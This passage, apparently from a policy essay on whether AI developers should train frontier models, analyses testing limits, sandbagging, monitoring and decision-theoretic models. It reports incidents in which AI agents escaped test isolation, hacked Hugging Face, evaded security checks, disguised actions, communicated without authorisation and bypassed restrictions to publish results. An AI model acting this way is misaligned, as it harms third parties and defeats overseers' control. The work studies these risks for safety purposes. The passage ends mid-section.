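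Anthropic handles the same danger differently in Fable, another of its models. According to Willison, Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn flaws into attacks. A company can't choose between restricting the users and restricting the model until it has a model whose refusals it can test.

### Why a low score proves little

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it, but a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the test may have been bad. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from hacking. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better agent software, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

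On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers read through its attempts and found that it often stopped early because it had concluded that a flaw could not be exploited. Its score may therefore partly reflect how readily it stops, and an attacker might get better results by telling it to keep trying.

Even a long run of failures leaves room for a dangerous success rate. If a model fails all n independent attempts, the highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from solving

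(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If testers try n times and fail every time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3/n for large n. After 300 failures, the true rate could still be 1%, and at that rate a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million failures in a row. The calculation also assumes that attackers will use the same prompts and software as the testers, and they probably won't.

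A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task in testing might later learn the missing skill from documents in a user's prompt. Testers also have to think of a danger before they can test for it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genetic data might identify biological threats that no human expert has considered.

These problems matter less when a test finds a dangerous capability. A working attack on real software is good evidence of danger however the testers obtained it.

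### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may work out that it is being tested. If it has goals its developer would object to, it could then do badly on purpose to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Developers can try to expose sandbagging by training the model on examples of the skill, such as known software flaws with their solutions. A model that already has the skill should then improve very quickly. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this fails for skills beyond any human's, because nobody has examples to train on.

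Testers can also give the model what looks like a chance to do harm unnoticed. If the model takes it, the developer has found an important problem, but if it doesn't, the model may be well behaved or may have recognised the test. Reading the model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5, helps to tell these two cases apart, but only as long as the model writes down what actually drives its behaviour.

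Some models also reason about how a test will be graded, and this can make them behave worse. During OpenAI's ExploitGym tests in July 2026, some agents found the benchmark's paper and code on the internet. Most already had the required answers by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got them, so they kept attacking another company's systems, in many cases for days. OpenAI later found that its own version of the grader had no such check, so the extra effort could not have improved their scores.

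### Tests that have become too easy

A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. It can then no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one or show that a model is safely below a threshold.

METR's time horizons have had this problem. Most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model can do almost all of the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures and on the curve researchers fit to the results. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. ErnestScribbler calculated that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

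Kinniment and colleagues responded in November 2026 with much longer tasks and some that a computer cannot grade. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so those tasks are no longer much use for showing what models cannot do. Models still have plenty of room to improve on some tests of judgement. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. But a company can learn little from that result about whether its model can attack a power grid.

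Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks for METR's set would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

That is a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. Time is the bigger problem. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with a 27-hour horizon will have a successor with a 32-hour horizon in less than a month. The new tasks could be out of date before the specialists finish them.

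### What only real use revealed

Some failures appear only when a model does real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, and the model soon behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not revealed.

In one case, OpenAI staff had told a model to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited the method. The method was only a better way to train a small language model, so no harm was done, but OpenAI could not have taken back a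 dangerous result either.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised its actions to get past a security check. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and many of OpenAI's controls examined only one action at a time. Its tests were also designed for models that worked for shorter periods.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that follows the work throughout and can stop it. The company then replayed a few of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

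OpenAI found problems that its tests had missed and corrected them before many people had access, which is fairly good evidence for limited release. It is weaker evidence that the corrections will hold in new situations, because OpenAI checked the safeguards against the same failures it had designed them around. Limited release also worked only because the first failures were mild. If the model had published instructions for a weapon, pausing access afterwards would have helped little.

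### Danger before public release

Testing a product just before sale makes sense when the main danger is to the buyer, as with cars and toys. METR argues that powerful AI models are different because they can endanger the public while still inside the company.

Anyone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards, and tests of the product do little to prevent this. Staff might also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. METR thinks society probably does not want a few employees to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. The model itself might pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR worries that such a model could sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers outside the company, possibly during training.

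METR also considers training much less reversible than release or internal use. A company can end the risk from customers' use or its own by stopping that use. Stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. The company could delete them, but it may be reluctant to delete something it has just paid for, and deletion would not help if someone already had a copy.

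METR still considers testing before release necessary, but it wants companies to test earlier too, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wants them to forecast what future models will be able to do and avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle. They would secure their weights before building more powerful models, just as laboratories take security measures before handling dangerous pathogens.

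The first serious public examples concern unintended actions by models. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported such cases in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access escaped their isolation during tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for answers to the ExploitGym test. At Hugging Face they ran programs on dozens of servers, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform.

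Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. By the time OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had run the tests without the protections that normally stop customers from using them for high-risk hacking.

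The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule requiring tests only before public release would not have covered it. The prototype was also about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model with a smaller part in the incident, so a forecast based on size alone would not have singled it out as unusually dangerous.

The clearest warnings came during training. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. OpenAI later found that during a run that contributed to the prototype, agents had increasingly communicated with each other without authorisation, tried to search for hidden files, and tried to probe the limits of the surrounding systems. Training had then reinforced this behaviour.

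An internal team noticed some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that on the day agents reached OpenAI's cloud systems, another internal model from the same family as Astra used material left behind by earlier agents to gain its own administrator access.

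The test itself seems to have encouraged the behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Few agents gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Some refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A developer that looked at only a handful of runs might have seen just the well-behaved agents.

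OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how the models had behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their report runs to 91 pages, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the weeks of training in which the behaviour developed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the investigators found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but had made less effort to avoid people.

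### Similar cases at Anthropic

Anthropic found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, which is a problem if its actions affect real systems.

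Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also shows that such a case can go unnoticed for months. One of the four happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in July when searching about 141,000 test records, and found it only in August while preparing records for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

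In October 2026, Anthropic reported a wider range of milder incidents from testing and internal use. Claude had run commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data and got around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

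Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations and gave few details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot easily check how severe the cases were.

None of these cases at either company came close to a catastrophe, and the models were mostly trying to complete their assigned tasks. But the cases show that METR's concern about unintended actions is realistic, and that a developer may take weeks or months to notice such actions.

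### How much security and isolation can help

A company could accept all of this and still train its next model, arguing that better precautions would have prevented the incidents. That is largely right for the cases so far. Anthropic could have avoided its four break-ins by checking that the test computers were offline. OpenAI had monitors that check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

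That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour after the incident. The agents' intentions were also unusually easy to read. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while discussing the attack. A model that did not write down its intentions would be harder to catch.

Monitoring need not interfere with the test. Safeguards that make a model refuse to hack would prevent testers from measuring how well it can hack, but a monitor can let the model try and intervene only if it leaves the test environment. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in RL training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In the July incident, nearly eight weeks passed between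 the first unauthorised internet access and the alarm that led OpenAI to uncover the attack.

Isolation is more difficult. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment beforehand, but it had left one service available so that models could install software, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in that service. A computer with all the necessary software preinstalled and no outside connection would be safer, but it would take longer to prepare and be less like the systems a model works with in real use. Developers should be least confident in isolation when a model is good at finding unknown flaws. Several separate barriers are better than one, especially if a breach of any of them triggers an alarm.

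A company may have to slow down to introduce these measures, which is partly why OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident. But if a company puts them in place before a run, it can monitor RL from the first day, which is when the warning signs appeared in May.

Precautions against misuse by staff are more familiar. A company can limit who has access to a model, record what they do with it and require a second person to approve sensitive work. These measures are least effective against the senior people who control them.

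Monitoring a model's behaviour does little to stop outsiders from stealing it. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred researchers from using it, which makes theft harder, but the weights still need protection. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models. A company can reduce this risk by improving its security before training, as METR recommends. If it cannot reach the security the planned model would need, even excellent tests of the finished model will come too late, because the weights will already exist.

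## What deciding early costs, and when waiting for a measurement is worth it

Testing a finished model gives better evidence than forecasting, but the company has to create the model first, and the model may then leak or escape. Whether the evidence justifies that risk depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous, how good the tests are, how well the company can contain a model it withholds, and how large the benefits and harms would be. Nobody knows these numbers well, but estimating them still helps because the decision is far more sensitive to some of them than to others.

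### The choice as a decision tree

A decision tree lists choices and chance events in the order they happen. In this one, a company first chooses whether to train a model. If it does, it tests the model and releases it only if it passes. The numbers below are invented, and the gains and losses are for society as a whole.

- Forgoing training is worth 0.
- Training and testing cost 2.
- Releasing a safe model is worth 10, and releasing a dangerous one costs 100.
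- A dangerous model that the company withholds still leaks with a probability of 5%, which also costs 100.
- The test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones.

If the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, training leads to one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Result, including the cost of training | Probability × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes, released | 72% | +8 | +5.76 |
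| Safe, wrongly blocked | 8% | −2 | −0.16 |
| Dangerous, missed, released | 4% | −102 | −4.08 |
| Dangerous, caught, contained | 15.2% | −2 | −0.30 |
| Dangerous, caught, leaked | 0.8% | −102 | −0.82 |

The last column adds up to 0.4, so training is very slightly better than forgoing it. For any probability of danger p, the sum is

−2 + 9(1 − p) − 20p − 4p = 7 − 33p

The 9 is the value of a safe release times the 90% chance that a safe model passes the test. The 20 is the expected harm from dangerous models that the test misses, and the 4 is the expected harm from dangerous models that the test catches but the company fails to contain. Training is better than not training only if p is below 7/33, or about 21%.

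At p = 0.2, training is worth only 0.4, assuming a 5% chance of a leak. If that chance were above 7.5%, the company should not start, and at 15% training would be worth −1.2. Better tests would help more than better security here. Halving the share of dangerous models that the test misses raises the value to 2.3, while eliminating leaks altogether raises it only to 1.2. But if the test missed only 2% of dangerous models, leaks would cause most of the remaining harm, and better security would help more.

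### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns a fact before choosing. For perfect information, which settles the matter completely, it is

E[max U(a, s)] − max E[U(a, s)]

U(a, s) is the result of choosing action a when the true state is s. E is the average over the possible states, and max means choosing the best action. In the first term the company learns the state before it chooses, while in the second it has to choose one action for all states.

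With no test and no other evidence, training and releasing a model at p = 0.2 would be worth −14, so the company would not train and would get 0. If it knew in advance whether the model would be dangerous, it would train only in the 80% of cases where the model would not be, and gain 8 each time. Perfect information before training is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

A perfect test of the finished model is worth only 5, because the company has to build the model before testing it. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the company has still paid for training, and the model may leak. These losses come to 7 for each dangerous model, or 1.4 when averaged over all models. The imperfect test in the example is worth just 0.4.

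A crude forecast can be worth more than the test. Suppose a forecast sorts planned runs into a third with a 50% chance of danger and two thirds with a 5% chance, so the average is still 20%. The company skips the risky third and trains and tests the others, which are worth 5.35 each, so the average across all planned runs is about 3.6. The forecast has added 3.2, eight times as much as the test was worth without it, because it keeps the company from building most of the dangerous models, which the test cannot do. Nobody has shown that forecasts of dangerous capabilities are good enough to sort runs this well, but the example suggests that improving them may be more valuable than it looks.

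Information is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. If p is below about 1.3%, the company in the example should release the model even after a failed test, because the failure would very probably be a false alarm. The test is also worthless if the company intends to release the model whatever the result, perhaps because it has promised customers a date.

### Keeping options open

Waiting can be valuable even when acting now looks profitable. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer cannot restore the land after building on it, but will learn more about its value by waiting. They concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public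 forests, and concluded that planners who replace each uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the gain from keeping the choice open as

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₀ is the later benefit if the land is still wild, and B₁ is the later benefit if somebody has built on it. The first term is the benefit the owner expects from deciding once the facts are known. The second is the benefit the owner expects from deciding now, based on averages. The difference is never negative. It has the same form as the value of information but applies only if the owner has not already built. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that the difference cannot exceed the value of information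 in the whole decision problem.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to business investment, where a firm can wait for "better (but never complete) information". Fisher retells their example of a factory that makes one widget per period forever. To use invented numbers, suppose the factory costs 1,000, a widget sells for 100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to 150 or 50 with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the widgets from a factory built now are worth 1,100 on average, for a profit of 100. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price has risen, and its profit is then 650. Since the chance of that is one half, waiting is worth 295 after discounting by a year. The firm should therefore wait, even though the factory passes the usual test of profitability. Fisher proved that this option value is formally the same as the one in the environmental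 literature.

Being unsure about a model is not enough reason for a company never to train it. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis explains that option value requires uncertainty, something irreversible, and an opportunity to learn more. Fisher stresses that postponing is valuable only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. The owner of the land learns what it is worth simply as time passes. A company that puts off training does learn something from its own small experiments, from better forecasting methods and from competitors' models, but it can learn much of what it wants to know about the planned model only by training it.

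Both training and not training can also have effects that are hard to reverse. A company that trains a model can still choose whether to release it, but may not be able to return to a world without the model, even by deleting the weights. A company that does not train can usually do so later, but it loses the benefits in the meantime and may also lose staff or customers that it cannot easily win back.

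Environmental economists have met the same conflict. In *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, Pindyck weighs the money spent on a policy that can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, against the lasting damage the policy would avoid, which is a reason to act early. According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the unrecoverable spending is often the larger consideration. This need not hold for AI, where a stolen model could do harm that no later spending would repair. But it does show that preserving nature, or the world, as it is isn't always the flexible choice.

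Waiting often avoids the worst outcomes of both options. In the worked example, if waiting would give the company the forecast described above, training at once would be better only if the delay reduced the value of a safe release from 10 to below about 4.4. If the company would learn nothing by waiting, even a small loss of value would be reason enough not to wait.

The theory is also simplest for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann notes that some of its conclusions need modifying when the decision-maker can choose among many levels of development, as a company can when it chooses the size of its next model.

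### Models in which learning takes only time

Economists have begun to build these ideas into models of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With some probability the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The longer nothing happens, the less likely a disaster becomes. If μ is the current probability that one will ever happen, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at the rate

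λμ(1 − μ)

Society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm. In one illustration, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

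If the technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The paper gives two reasons why faster growth can justify slower adoption. The damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology can do more harm. And when future gains are very large, a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

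Companies left to themselves move too fast in this model because they count only the harm they would bear. In the worked example, a company that bore only a tenth of the harm but received all the benefits would train at any p up to 61%, instead of 21%. At p = 10%, it would even release an AI model that had failed the test.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They say they assume this partly for simplicity, and the whole case for delay depends on it.

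### Models in which somebody has to try it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. In Gans's model there are two periods, and society can discover harm only by using AI. The more it uses AI in the first period, the more likely it is to find out. Using AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, also damage d, which is larger than b. If society can stop using AI as soon as it finds harm, full adoption in the first period is worth

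b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

Here μ is the probability of harm at the outset and δ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the reward for learning, since society goes on using AI only if it has proved harmless. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a society that could learn nothing would adopt AI only if μ were below 25%. With learning, it should adopt at any μ up to about 39%, so it should accept an expected loss at first in order to find out. (The formula Gans's draft prints for this limit has a minus sign where the expression above requires a plus.)

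If adoption is irreversible, the advice depends on what the planner would have done without any prospect of learning. An optimistic planner, who would have adopted AI fully, should hold some of it back, while a pessimistic planner, who would have avoided AI altogether, may want to try a little. Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can find harm without any adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Lab learning never speeds up adoption in the first period, and it slows adoption if the planner is optimistic and the choice is irreversible.

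Testing a finished model is lab learning for the decision to release it, because the company can test without releasing, but it is learning by doing for the decision to train it, because it requires training the model first. Somebody can therefore accept Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for caution about release and still think that a company should train the model to study it. Gans's argument for going ahead is strongest when the company can undo its decision, and a model whose weights may leak falls somewhere between his two cases.

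Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a developer that can try an algorithm on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. The size of the group depends on a ratio:

future gains expected from what the test reveals ÷ expected net harm of the test today

The future gains include only the cases in which the results favour release, because otherwise the developer withdraws the algorithm and loses nothing further. A regulator would choose a smaller test group than the developer, because the regulator counts harm to everybody and is assumed to be less optimistic. The best policy in the paper has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial. If it requires a trial, it then uses the results to approve or ban the algorithm. The paper treats Anthropic's restricted release of Claude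 Mythos as a real trial of this kind.

The paper's model starts with an algorithm that already exists, but two of its details also matter for the decision to train. First, if release cannot be undone, the future gains from a trial drop to zero, and a regulator who expects net harm should not allow even a small trial. Second, the model leaves out the fixed cost of running a test, though the paper notes that with such a cost, it would be best neither to test nor to release some algorithms. For a frontier model, this fixed cost is enormous because it includes the training run and the risk of creating the model. In the worked example, it is best neither to test nor to release any planned model with a probability of danger above 21%.

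*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns some things by scaling up its technology, which it cannot reverse, and others by waiting. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, only that the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. To get the best outcome in the worst case, the regulator limits how far the firm may scale up by each date and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. The limit follows the path that the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. A firm that scales up more slowly than the limit allows has probably learned something worrying, and because society is more cautious than the firm, society also benefits from the slower pace.

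### When committing early is cheap

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) directly estimates the loss from committing before the facts are known. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its compute among research that makes models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. A regulator has to fix the shares without knowing which of 13 possibilities describes how well safety research works. Under each possibility, a rule's regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with what a fully informed regulator could have achieved. The regulator picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest, which economists call minimising the maximum regret.

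In ten of the 13 cases, safety research does nothing to make models more capable, and the fixed rule came within 0.28 percentage points of the informed choice at every budget Gan tried. Knowing more about safety research would hardly have changed which shares were best in those cases. In the other three, safety research also speeds up capability research, and the shortfall was much larger, at up to 5.9 points in one of the main comparisons. The missing fact matters there because the research's effect on capability changes how much safety work the regulator can fit within the budget.

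This is encouraging for rules such as a minimum share of compute for safety research. It provides little evidence about forgoing a training run, where the best decision changes completely depending on whether the model would be dangerous, which isn't yet known. Gan also compared only rules with constant shares, chosen from a fixed set, in a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

### Probabilities that nobody can justify

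Critics of such calculations can fairly question how p is estimated. No company has a record of enough similar models to calculate how often they prove dangerous, and experts who look at the same evidence can disagree by a factor of ten.

The company only needs to know whether p is above or below 21%, and a vague forecast may be enough for that. If reasonable estimates run from 1% to 10%, training is the better choice across that range. If they run from 5% to 50%, the value of training ranges from +5.35 to −9.5, so the company can't tell from the forecast whether to train. It then has a good reason to look for better evidence before it starts.

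The company could also use Gan's method, which ignores the probabilities and keeps the greatest possible regret as small as it can be. If the company forgoes training and the model would have been safe, it has missed a gain of 8, because with hindsight it would have released the model without relying on the imperfect test. If it trains and tests a model that proves dangerous, it loses 26 on average. Under this method, it should therefore forgo training. But the answer would be the same if the chance of danger were one in a billion, which is a serious weakness. Minimising regret works better for choosing between several moderate rules, as Gan does, than for a choice where one possible outcome is a disaster.

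A regulator using Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit does not have to know how the company learns, but still needs an initial estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful.

### Harms that swamp the sum

The harm of 100 assigned to a dangerous release was arbitrary, and some people fear far larger harms. In the example, as the harm grows, the probability of danger at which training stops being worthwhile falls almost in proportion.

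| Cost of a dangerous release or leak | Train only if the probability of danger is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% |

In the last row, the company would have to distinguish a chance of one in 20,000 from one in 50,000, and no forecast or test is nearly that precise. Anyone who enters human extinction in the table as a large enough loss can rule out almost any activity this way, including some that nobody worries about.

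Not training a model may also carry some risk of catastrophe, for instance because a safe model would have helped defend against dangerous ones. In that case, only the difference between the risks of training and not training matters. That difference may be small, and it may be unclear which risk is larger. But this is a weak reason to train if the company can't explain specifically how its model would reduce the danger.

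Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large, irreversible damage makes a longer delay worthwhile, even if the expected damage is small. They assume that a loss twice as large is twice as bad for society, but warn that this may not hold for risks to human survival.

### Rivals who train anyway

A company may argue that forgoing training achieves nothing because a competitor will build the same model. Suppose a rival is going to train a similar model that is dangerous in exactly the same cases, and that the harm can happen only once. If the rival causes the harm with probability r whenever the models are dangerous, the company's own run is worth

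7 − 9p − 24p(1 − r)

If a rival will certainly cause the harm, r is 1, and training is worthwhile as long as p is no higher than 78%. If the rival is exactly as careful as the company, r is only 0.24, because the rival's tests catch most dangerous models and it contains most of those it catches. The limit on p then rises only from 21% to 26%. The argument that a rival will train the model anyway is therefore strong only if the rival is reckless.

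A rival also reduces how much the company's model adds for society. If society would get half the benefit from the rival's model anyway, the company's safe release is worth 5 instead of 10. Against the careful rival, the limit drops to 11%, which is lower than with no rival. A company sees this differently because it may care a great deal about which of the two gets the customers.

The formula leaves out how rivals respond to each other. A developer that holds back may persuade a competitor to do the same, or may let that competitor take the lead. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks the case for an idealised form of restraint is strong, and that the hard questions are about how it would work in practice. He worries about losing ground to authoritarian governments and about international controls that would concentrate power. He also points out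 that better algorithms make any compute outside the controls steadily more powerful. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

### Lost benefits and lost safety research

Forgoing a safe model means losing its benefits, which are easy to overlook because nobody can point to the people it would have helped. *Radical Optionality* describes a common version of this argument, which compares early rules against speculative AI risks to the regulation of nuclear energy, which arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean electricity. In the worked example, doubling the value of a safe release raises the limit for training from 21% to 38%.

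The cost depends a lot on whether the company forgoes the model for good or only delays it, and also on what happens to the computers in the meantime. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement that its compute is "a single, fungible pool" and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If so, a company that calls off a run can recover some of the loss by using the chips to serve waiting customers, but hardware that suits only training would sit idle.

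Safety researchers may also need to study strong models, and a company that never trains any could fall behind in understanding how such models fail. If, in the example, studying the model were worth 3 whether or not the company released it, the limit would rise to 30%. But researchers can learn a good deal from existing models, and more time would help them too. Carlsmith's case for restraint starts from the fact that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it.

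In Gan's model, slowing capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to the risks of the current level for longer. In the main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowered that chance by less than one further percentage point at the same budget, but by 9 to 16 points at a budget six times as large. The advice to do safety work early, relative to serving customers, can reverse only if stronger models make safety research more than three times as productive over the period. That could happen, since AI now does a growing share of research, and it would strengthen the case for training the stronger model first.

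### Who should have to prove what

When a forecast is too uncertain to settle whether to train a model, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The company could be allowed to train unless someone shows that the model would be dangerous, or it could be required to show first that the model would be safe enough. A 2023 open letter, quoted by Gans, called for a six-month pause and for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

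The worked example suggests that "beyond a reasonable doubt" is about the right standard for very large harms but too strict for modest ones. Mistakenly forgoing a safe run loses the value of training and testing a safe model, which is 7, while mistakenly training a dangerous model loses 26. Training is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of danger is below 7/(7 + 26), or about 21%. The limit for release is stricter, about 9.5%, because no further test can catch a dangerous model before it reaches the public. If the harms are ten times as large, the limits fall to 2.8% for training and 1.0% for release.

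It makes sense to have the developer produce the evidence, because it knows the most about the planned model, can run the small experiments, and will earn most of the profit. The same reasons make it a poor judge of the result. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the laboratories best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. The paper also warns that even slightly over-optimistic developers keep finding reasons to continue that a regulator with the same beliefs would reject, and that without a hard limit the resulting damage has no upper bound.

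Financial penalties do not fully solve the problem. Guerreiro and colleagues show that making developers pay for the harm they cause would work if everybody agreed about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and goes ahead anyway. A tax based on the developer's stated beliefs would give it a reason to misstate them. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want a regulator to decide based on test results, which do not depend on what the developer claims to believe.

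There are no test results for a model before it is trained. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody can yet rigorously justify a forecast of dangerous capabilities, requiring proof of safety before training would in effect ban every large run, including the harmless ones. A more workable standard would require a separate justification for each increase in scale, as METR suggests, and more evidence for larger increases or newer training methods.

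The standard should also depend on what the developer would have to give up. Suppose a short delay would cause a loss of 1 if the model is safe, and would show whether the model is dangerous before training began. The delay is then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1/27, or about 4%. Asking a company to wait three months for a promising new test should therefore require much less evidence than asking it to abandon the model.

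## What company policies and laws require before training starts

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to show that a planned model will be safe before training it. A developer must tell EU officials about a very large training run, and the two states regulate the companies that carry out such runs, but none of them can forbid a run in advance. Some company policies have promised more. Anthropic made the best-known promise, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but removed it in February 2026.

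### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its 2023 policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place, or else stop training the model and not release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

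A test result from a checkpoint or a finished model triggered Anthropic's promise. Starting a run did not, so the promise protected the world only if the tests gave a warning in time. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the safety buffer it had promised.

The promise also had gaps. Anthropic had defined the safeguards for its second and third safety levels in detail but left those for the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, planning to fill them in later. If it had paused at one of those higher levels, it would not have known what it had to do to resume. A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

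### Why Anthropic removed it

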